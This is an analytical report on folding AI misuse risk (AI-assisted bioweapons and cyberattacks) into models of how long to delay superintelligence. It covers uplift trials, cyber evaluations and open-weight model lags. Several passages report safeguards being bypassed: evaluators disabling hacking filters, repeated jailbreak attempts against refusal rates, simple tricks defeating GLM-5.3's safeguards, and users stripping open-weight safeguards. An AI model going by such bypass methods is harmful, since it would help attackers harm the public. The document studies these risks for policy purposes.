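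AI risks can overlap even within a single list. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a study in which experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They gave 21.5% to AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes weapons development and cyber offences. The list also has a separate risk for cyberattacks and the development or use of weapons. A bioweapon that someone designed with AI fits both categories, so adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

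The broadest definition of AI risk would include any catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented. Even a nuclear war during a pause might count, because a superintelligence launched earlier might have stopped it. Almost all background risk would then also be AI risk, and the two inputs of a delay model would no longer be separate.

### Overlaps and gaps between borrowed figures

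According to McCaslin and colleagues, the median expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%. If an analyst uses that figure for launch risk and includes Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics in the background risk, the model counts AI-assisted pandemics twice. If the analyst instead takes both figures from Ord, the model counts them only in the background risk. If the analyst keeps Ord's figure for unaligned AI but builds the background risk from natural disasters and nuclear war, the model leaves them out.

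Two Metaculus forecasts show how large the overlap could be. Users give a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure, and a companion question gives 23% for biotechnology. Together, the two causes would cover 48% of cases if no catastrophe could count as both, but only 25% if every catastrophe due to biotechnology also counted as an AI failure. The forecasts alone do not show where in that range the true figure lies.

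*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an EA Forum post, gives probabilities as of September 2023 for a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The probability is 6.16% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 1.52% for one caused by biotechnology. A reader pointed out that the causes are not mutually exclusive, since a nuclear war might happen in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. This hardly matters at such low probabilities, because the chance of both an AI catastrophe and a separate biological one would be about 0.09% if the two were independent. But if the same pandemic can count under both headings, the overlap could be as large as 1.52%, the full biotechnology estimate.

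In the same post, the AI figure rose from 3.06% to 6.16% between June 2022 and September 2023, while the biotechnology figure fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. Chatbots became widely available in that period. Forecasters may have become less worried about engineered pandemics, or some may have begun to think of them as an AI danger. In either case, an analyst who updated only the biotechnology figure would record a fall in risk.

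Double counting can also happen within the background risk alone. A good estimate of pandemic risk should already allow for the technology attackers will have. Suppose biologists estimate the risk at 1.5% a year because they expect attackers to use AI. If an analyst then adds 1.2 percentage points from a study of AI's effect, the background risk rises to 2.7%. This is nearly twice the correct figure, because the analyst has added the risk attributed to AI to an estimate that already included it.

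It is often impossible to tell how much AI an older forecast already includes. The XPT ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants gave their overall expectation for the century. Williams notes that this required them to make their own assumptions about future policies, and suggests that later studies ask for forecasts under specified policies, which a delay model needs. If some participants already expected governments to restrict dangerous AI, their estimates include part of the benefit of a slowdown, and an analyst who subtracts that benefit again underestimates the risk.

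One way to look for double counting is to compare estimates for the separate dangers with an estimate of the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes. A reader of the announcement compiled the medians for separate causes, which were about 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. These add up to less than half the total, so there is no sign that double counting inflated it. But this is a weak test, because medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of a combined one, and missing causes could hide an overlap. At least one cause, natural pathogens, is missing from the list, and *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* points out that the tournament's question on non-anthropogenic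 risks excluded it too.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risk. Some of this could be because they counted the same AI-assisted attacks in several answers, but general pessimism would produce the same pattern.

For biological risk, the choice of source can matter more than any overlap. Williams compares estimates of the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe over roughly a century. Ord's is 3.3%, the median of the XPT's biorisk experts is 1.01%, and the median of its superforecasters is 0.012%. The estimates cover slightly different outcomes, and only seven biorisk experts answered. Using each figure as the whole background hazard in Binder's main example gives a best wait of about 41 years for Ord's, 50 for the experts' and 95 for the superforecasters'.

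The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that they were about equally accurate overall, so past accuracy does not yet settle which group to trust. The answer format can also affect estimates. In a survey of the general public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds rather than percentages. Experts are probably less sensitive to this, but borrowed figures are still unlikely to fit together precisely, even when their definitions match.

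### What the error does to the recommended delay

The main example of Binder's rule shows how much these mistakes can change the answer. Launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Suppose misuse adds 0.4 percentage points a year, which comes to about 4% over a decade. An analyst could leave misuse out, raise the background hazard to 0.5%, raise the starting launch risk to 24%, or raise both and count it twice.

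The last two columns of the table give the probability of the good ending. One is calculated from the analyst's own inputs, and the other is the true probability if misuse is a steady hazard of 0.4 points a year until launch and the delay doesn't change that rate.

| Where misuse counts | Background hazard per year | Starting launch risk | Best wait | Good ending, by the analyst's inputs | Good ending, if misuse is a steady hazard |
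|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.1% | 20% | 30 years | 96.1% | 85.2% |
| Background | 0.5% | 20% | 14 years | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Launch risk | 0.1% | 24% | 32 years | 95.9% | 84.6% |
| Both | 0.5% | 24% | 16 years | 87.8% | 88.6% |

If misuse is a steady hazard, leaving it out lowers humanity's chance of success by 3.4 percentage points compared with the 14-year wait. The analyst would also expect a 96% chance of success when the real chance was 85%. Counting misuse as both AI risk and background risk in this case makes the wait two years too long, but lowers the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

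The result changes if the policy that postpones superintelligence also prevents the attacks by keeping dangerous chatbots out of attackers' hands. The true background hazard then remains 0.1%. An analyst who had counted misuse as background risk would launch after 14 years with a 93.9% chance of success, although waiting 30 years would have raised it to 96.1%.

Misuse has such different effects in the two places because of the logarithm in Binder's formula, which can be written as

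t = (1/λ) × [ln r₀ + ln((δ + λ)/δ)]

Raising the starting launch risk r₀ from 20% to 24% multiplies it by 1.2, which lengthens the wait by 10 × ln 1.2, or 1.8 years. Raising the background hazard δ from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by five and shortens the wait by 15.7 years. The two effects add, so counting misuse in both places makes the wait 13.9 years shorter than leaving it out.

Checking that all of the misuse is counted exactly once would not be enough, because the best wait also depends on how the misuse is split between background risk and launch risk. If the analyst put half in each, the background risk would be 0.3%, the launch risk 22% and the best wait 20 years, which is six years longer than if all of the misuse were in the background.

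Leaving out even a small misuse risk can change the wait substantially. When launch risk includes no misuse, adding the first 0.2 points to the background risk shortens the wait from 30 years to 19, and adding another 0.2 points shortens it by only five more years. An estimate that missed half of the misuse would therefore capture more than two-thirds of the change, while one that missed all of it would be wrong by almost 16 years.

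Several assumptions lie behind these figures. The most generous is that, in the 24% case, the four points of misuse fall by 10% a year along with the other 20. Without that assumption, adding misuse at launch hardly affects the wait. If m is a fixed chance of a catastrophic attack, independent of the other risks, the probability of the good ending is

V(t) = exp(−δt) × (1 − m) × (1 − r(t))

The factor 1 − m reduces the value of every launch date by the same proportion, so the best date is still 30 years away. The two extra years in the table come entirely from the assumption that waiting makes misuse less likely.

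The 4% figure also assumes an arbitrary ten years of exposure, but the resulting wait is 32 years, over which a hazard of 0.4 points a year would add up to about 12%. If the analyst chose 30 years instead of ten, the launch risk would start at about 31% and the wait would be nearly 35 years. Converting a yearly hazard into a one-off risk requires choosing how long the exposure lasts, which is what the model is supposed to work out.

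The background case assumes that the hazard is the same every year, begins at once, and ends completely with a successful launch. It also assumes that each attack is severe enough to end humanity's prospects. The earlier estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, and humanity could recover from almost all of these. An analyst who entered the difference of 1.2 percentage points as an extinction hazard would greatly exaggerate the reason to hurry, even if they counted every attack exactly once.

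Where misuse is counted matters more for someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly safe. If launch risk starts at only 2%, the best wait without misuse is seven years. Counting misuse as background risk makes it best to launch immediately. Adding the same misuse estimate to launch risk instead raises that risk to 6% and extends the best wait to 18 years. Counting it in both places gives a wait of a little over two years.

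Compared with leaving misuse out, double counting it can shorten or lengthen the best wait, depending on the model's aim. It shortens the wait in Binder's model but can lengthen it in Bostrom's simplest model, where the best wait with a 20% launch risk and no misuse is about three and a half months. Counting misuse as background risk raises yearly mortality from 2.5% to 2.9% and removes the wait, while counting it as AI risk raises launch risk to 24% and extends the wait to about two years. Counting it both ways gives a wait of about 11 months.

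Double counting shortens the delay only if it raises the acceptable launch risk, the level at which launching becomes worthwhile, by a larger proportion than the starting risk. It multiplies the starting risk by 1.2 in both models. In Binder's model, it also raises the acceptable risk almost fivefold, from 1% to 4.8%, so humanity reaches that level much sooner. In Bostrom's model, ordinary deaths already make a launch risk of 19.4% acceptable, and the extra deaths raise this only to 21.9%, or by about 13%, so the delay gets longer.

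## How much does AI raise the risk of biological and cyber attacks?

A delay model needs an estimate of how much AI adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Nobody can measure this directly because such attacks are so rare. Researchers have instead asked experts for forecasts and tested whether AI makes people better at the tasks an attacker would face. They use "uplift" to mean the increase in an attacker's chance of success from having AI.

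### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% a year in the earlier example come from a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. In the survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%.

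The researchers then asked how the forecast would change if large language models turned out to have each of 13 capabilities in early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Some of the other capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount.

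Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested it in April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the survey, concludes that models have crossed this threshold.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now, because part of the increase may come from later models rather than from the test result itself. An expert who hears that a model will reach this level by early 2026 also learns that AI is progressing faster than expected, and will expect the models of 2028 to be even better.

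The earlier example used 0.3% as the risk without AI, but strictly it is a forecast for 2028 with whatever AI the expert thought likely. Suppose an expert gave the test result a 10% chance and put the risk at 1.5% if it happened. For the overall risk to be 0.3%, the expert would have to put the risk at about 0.17% if it did not happen. AI's contribution would then be 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.2. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

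The survey also asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most capable models' parameters private and made the models hard to trick into giving forbidden help, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed almost nine-tenths of the increase. A delay model's misuse term therefore depends heavily on policies that governments could adopt whatever they decide about superintelligence, and one of those policies regulates DNA sellers rather than AI.

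### What a laboratory trial found

Answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of hands-on laboratory work run by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants were trained only in safety, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

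Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

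Other measures suggest AI helped a little. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. They also finished one of the easier tasks about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. On the one task with enough successes to compare, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

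AI helps novices much more with work they can do at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trial in which novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on screen. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gain might have been larger, because participants in one difficult task received the key scientific paper in advance, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The review also describes two earlier tests that found no statistically significant effect: an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 and a RAND exercise in planning attacks.

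Multiplying the on-screen and laboratory figures to get an attacker's total gain would count any benefit of better answers twice. Participants in the laboratory trial could use AI for planning as well as for practical problems, so the 1.4 already includes any benefit of better answers to laboratory work. The large gap between the figures suggests that the novices struggled because they lacked practical skills, which are hard to learn from text.

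Neither figure covers a real attack from beginning to end. Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work and let participants treat the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make all the steps work together, so the success rates are probably too high for both groups. The ratio between the two rates could be too high or too low.

The trial is also out of date, since its participants finished in August 2025 and AI models have improved greatly since. It also excluded people with some university training in biology. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, they may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trained people also start with a better chance of success, so a small proportional gain among them could add more attacks than a large one among novices.

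### How the trial changed forecasts

Before the results came out, 77 people predicted them, including 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with the results.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
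| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The same people estimated the chance of a man-made outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. These figures include accidents such as laboratory leaks, so AI-enabled misuse can account for only part of them.

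The first of those medians, 0.3%, is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey's conditional forecast of 1.5%. Active Site first contacted the institute about its trial in August 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists. If the conditional forecast had been a good guide to what experts would believe once a model passed the test, the new forecasts should have been close to it. They were much lower, even though the new definition was slightly broader. The new forecasts came from different people, and some may not have known about o3's result or may have thought the test less informative than the first group did. Even so, the 1.5% looks more like an upper estimate than a current consensus.

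Parry and colleagues also asked what people would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in skill would thus roughly double the risk. One explanation is that novices account for only part of the danger. If a third of the original 0.3% came from novices and their share grew in proportion to their success rate, the total would be

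0.3 × (2/3 + 5 × 1/3) = 0.7%

Accidents, governments and trained attackers would make up the rest. This is only one reading of the answers. The forecasters may also have doubted that success in the trial would carry over to a real attack.

The increase of 0.4 percentage points happens to equal the illustrative misuse hazard in the earlier comparisons of delay models. There, the figure applied to extinction or to deaths across the whole population, whereas here it applies to outbreaks that might kill 100,000 people.

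The forecasters did not expect to see such a large effect soon. Their median prediction for novices with AI was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. So far, they have overestimated AI at the laboratory bench and underestimated it on the virology test. They also disagreed greatly with one another. The median of the original risk estimates was 0.3%, but the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

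### What AI can do in cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because an AI can carry out the whole attack itself on simulated computers. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026. The network had weak security and nobody defending it.

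By December, the AI Security Institute had built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

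OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On this test, AI went from no successes to 12 out of 12 in about four months. If misuse risk rises even roughly as fast as skill, a delay model that assumes a constant yearly rate of misuse will be wrong within months.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. No security team was watching for intruders, and the network had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access than the institute intended, so they started almost as if they already had a foothold in the network. The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. But the paper calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test shows only the minimum a model can do.

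The lack of defenders may matter most, because much of the recent progress may be in getting into networks that nobody is watching. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of one set of tasks on attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

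This result seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own classification. OpenAI considers a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The AI Security Institute says the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. The disagreement may be about whether Zero Energy counts as hardened, since it follows many good security practices but has no staff to respond to an attack.

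Tests without safeguards also overstate what most people can do with the public versions. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A determined attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. These safeguards don't stop someone who uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

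### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

A cyberattack usually requires finding a weakness in some software and then writing a program that exploits it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looks at these skills separately. It combines about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead.

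The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, the total number of serious weaknesses recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may have come from greater spending on the search rather than a more capable model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

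Once a software company finds and fixes a weakness, attackers can no longer use it. Skill at finding weaknesses can therefore raise or lower the risk of cyber attacks, depending on whether attackers or defenders apply it first, and a delay model has to account for both possibilities. Benchmark scores measure the skill but not who has it.

### How much of a real attack is due to AI?

Records of actual attacks would be better evidence than simulations, but they raise the problem of attribution again. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers were fixing weaknesses at record rates, while attacks had not risen to match. In early November, British officials expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents but had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks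 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

These statements can all be true. If criminals who used to break into networks by hand start using AI to do it, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total number of attacks stays the same. A delay model needs the change in the total, and a count of AI-assisted attacks can greatly overstate that change.

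A single case is no easier to interpret. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers who compromised the European Commission in October reportedly used an AI hacking framework called Artex. The NCSC says attackers using such frameworks are not exploiting new weaknesses, and that the tools the AI runs give a typical attacker "no new capability". Skilled attackers might therefore have got into the Commission's systems without AI. To know how much AI contributed, an investigator would have to find out whether these attackers were skilled enough to succeed without AI, how much longer they would have needed, and whether they would have tried.

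That last possibility could be the most important. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If AI made attacks ten times cheaper, criminals might try ten times as many targets, and successful attacks would also rise tenfold if the chance of success at each stayed the same. An investigator looking at any one of them might still conclude that it could have happened without AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

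In biology, the Active Site trial measured how often novices succeeded after researchers had recruited and paid them to try. It could not show whether access to AI would make more people attempt an attack, so even a finding of no uplift would not rule out an increase in risk.

### From large epidemics to extinction

Most of the forecasts above concern an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. Binder's model needs the chance of extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. If h is the yearly probability that AI adds to large epidemics, and q is the share of those epidemics that end humanity's prospects, then

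added extinction hazard = h × q

The surveys give values for h of about 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, although the lower value assumes much more capable AI assistance than the trial found. They do not give q, but it can be roughly estimated by dividing a forecast of extinction from engineered pathogens by the forecast of large man-made epidemics, which is 0.3% a year. Ord's 1 in 30 for the century is about 0.034% a year, which gives a q of 11%. The biorisk experts in the XPT put the century's risk at 1.01%, which gives 3.4%. The superforecasters put it at 0.012%, which gives 0.04%, or one epidemic in 2,500.

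The table applies these shares to the main example of Binder's rule, in which the best wait is 30 years without any AI-enabled epidemics.

| Source of the extinction estimate | Share of large epidemics that end humanity's prospects | Best wait if AI adds 0.4 points | Best wait if AI adds 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every large epidemic counts as extinction | 100% | 14 years | 6 years |
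| Ord | 11% | 26 years | 22 years |
| XPT biorisk experts | 3.4% | 29 years | 27 years |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.04% | 30 years | 30 years |

An analyst who entered the 1.2 points without converting them would shorten the wait by more than 24 years. Using Ord's estimate, the highest of the three, shortens it by about eight years, and using the superforecasters' estimate shortens it by a few weeks. The choice of q affects the wait more than whether AI adds 0.4 or 1.2 points.

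These shares are crude because they combine forecasts by different people about slightly different outcomes and compare a whole century with 2028 alone. If large man-made epidemics become more common later in the century, the true values of q are lower. The 0.3% also includes accidents, whereas a deliberate attacker might choose a more dangerous pathogen.

The value of q would probably also change as AI improved. A novice who used a chatbot to copy a known virus might cause many deaths but would probably not threaten humanity's survival. A well-trained team that used AI to design something worse could be much more dangerous, especially if it had specialised biological models. Help for novices could therefore raise h while lowering q, and help for experts could raise both. The trials with the clearest results tested novices, whose attacks probably matter least when modelling extinction risk.

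Some analysts might prefer to extrapolate from the sizes of epidemics. Suppose the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people falls in proportion to x to the power −α. The world's population is about 82,000 times the survey's threshold, so

q = 82,000^(−α)

q is 0.35% if α is 0.5, but only 0.0012%, almost 300 times smaller, if α is 1. We have no past extinctions to show which exponent would hold at the top of the range, and the formula leaves out practical obstacles, such as the need for a pathogen to reach people on remote islands.

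Bostrom's model counts deaths of people alive today, so it needs the average death toll rather than q. If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large epidemic and each one kills 20 million people, it adds an average of 240,000 deaths a year, or about 0.003% of the world's population. To add 0.4 points to yearly mortality, the average epidemic would have to kill 2.7 billion people. Even if every such epidemic killed everyone, mortality would rise by only 1.2 points, less than half of the doubling in Bostrom's table. On these forecasts, biological misuse alone cannot justify that doubling.

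### Why cyberattacks need a different conversion

There is no obvious way to estimate deaths from the number of networks an AI can break into. A cyberattack can kill people by shutting down a hospital or a power grid, but it would be more likely to threaten humanity by making another danger worse, so cyber capability is a risk factor in Ord's sense. For example, during a crisis between nuclear powers, an attack on warning systems might lead one side to believe that missiles were coming.

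AI-enabled cyberattacks could add little to the total risk even if AI becomes extremely good at hacking. The earlier estimate for natural threats, nuclear war and environmental damage combined was about 0.003% a year. If they doubled that, the background hazard in Binder's main example would rise from 0.1% to 0.103%, which would shorten the best wait by less than four months.

Cyberattacks could matter more through their effect on AI itself. If hackers stole the parameters of a model close to superintelligence, they or their government might deploy it with fewer precautions than its developer would. That would raise launch risk rather than background risk, so the same hacking skill could be a reason for both hurry and caution in different parts of a delay model.

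The case also looks different to a government concerned mainly with its own country. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could do lasting damage to a country without measurably raising the risk of human extinction.

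## Would slowing frontier AI also slow the rise in misuse risk?

A delay model can't use a fixed yearly hazard for misuse if the policy that delays superintelligence also keeps new tools from attackers. But attackers don't always need the newest model, and some of the AI that helps them would keep improving after frontier development stopped.

### Three ways to slow frontier AI

"Slowing AI" can mean at least three policies. Governments could stop any training run that would use more computing power than today's largest. Developers could finish new models but withhold them from the public, perhaps sharing them with a few trusted organisations. Or governments could limit computing power by restricting the sale or use of advanced chips.

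The table shows how each policy would affect the main sources of uplift if every country applied it.

| Source of uplift | Stopping larger training runs | Withholding finished models | Limiting computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models already published | No effect | No effect | Slows only very heavy use |
| Abilities that only larger new models have | Stops | Keeps from the public, barring theft | Slows |
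| Further training of existing models | No effect, unless the rule covers it | No effect on published models | Slows |
| Cheaper training methods | Little effect | Little effect | Slows, because experiments need chips |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Continues, up to the level of models on sale | Stops for the withheld models | Slows |
| Better tools around existing models | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
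| Specialised biological models | No effect, unless the limit is very low | No effect, unless the rule covers them | Little effect |
| Ordinary scientific progress | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

None of these policies can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once developers publish a model's parameters, they permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

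### Progress without larger training runs

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they produce a base model by training it to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, they train the base model to follow instructions, solve problems and use software. A rule against larger models mainly restricts pre-training.

Post-training alone can make a model more useful to hackers. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3, which has stronger hacking skills, in August. Z.ai says that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which also builds on an existing model, in November, while a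 much larger successor was behind schedule. A ban on larger training runs would probably have allowed both upgrades.

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or single arithmetic steps. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a tenth as many.

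The usual pace is slower than that comparison suggests. In 2024, researchers at the same organisation estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls to about a third after one year and an eighth after two. An elevenfold fall, like the one between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, would take more than two years. Moonshot may have used unusually efficient methods or saved work by learning from other companies' models. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be too high.

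Even at the slower pace, a fixed cap on training computing power would become less restrictive over time. After two years, a developer within the cap could build a model that would have needed eight times the permitted computing power at the start. A cap would also leave smaller developers room to grow. If governments set it at the amount used to train GPT-5, Moonshot could use 11 times as much computing power as it did for Kimi K2.5.

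Attackers can also get more from the same model, for example by connecting it to hacking software or letting it retry after a failure. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Repeated attempts are cheap. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that didn't get as far into the network.

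### How far behind are open-weight models?

If attackers get new abilities mainly from open-weight models, the time these models take to catch up with closed ones determines how soon a slowdown affects misuse. To measure this lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

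These estimates of the lag may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. If companies began withholding more models, the true lag could grow while the measured lag stayed the same.

The lag in hacking skill is more relevant to misuse. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of hacking tests.

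| What the researchers compared | Period or model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Hacking (AISI) | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
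| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Ordinary equipment may be enough to run a model that matches the frontier of a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year or less. A limit on data centre chips would do little to stop an attacker who had such a card and needed only those older abilities.

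All these lags come from a period when the frontier was advancing quickly, so they do not show how long followers would need to reach a frontier that had stopped. Catching up could be easier because the target would no longer be moving, or harder because there would be no newer models to learn from.

### What happened when a company withheld a model

In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected organisations, which comes close to a test of withholding a model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders with access found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

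The head start lasted less than five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing its parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, but never worked against the Claude models with safeguards.

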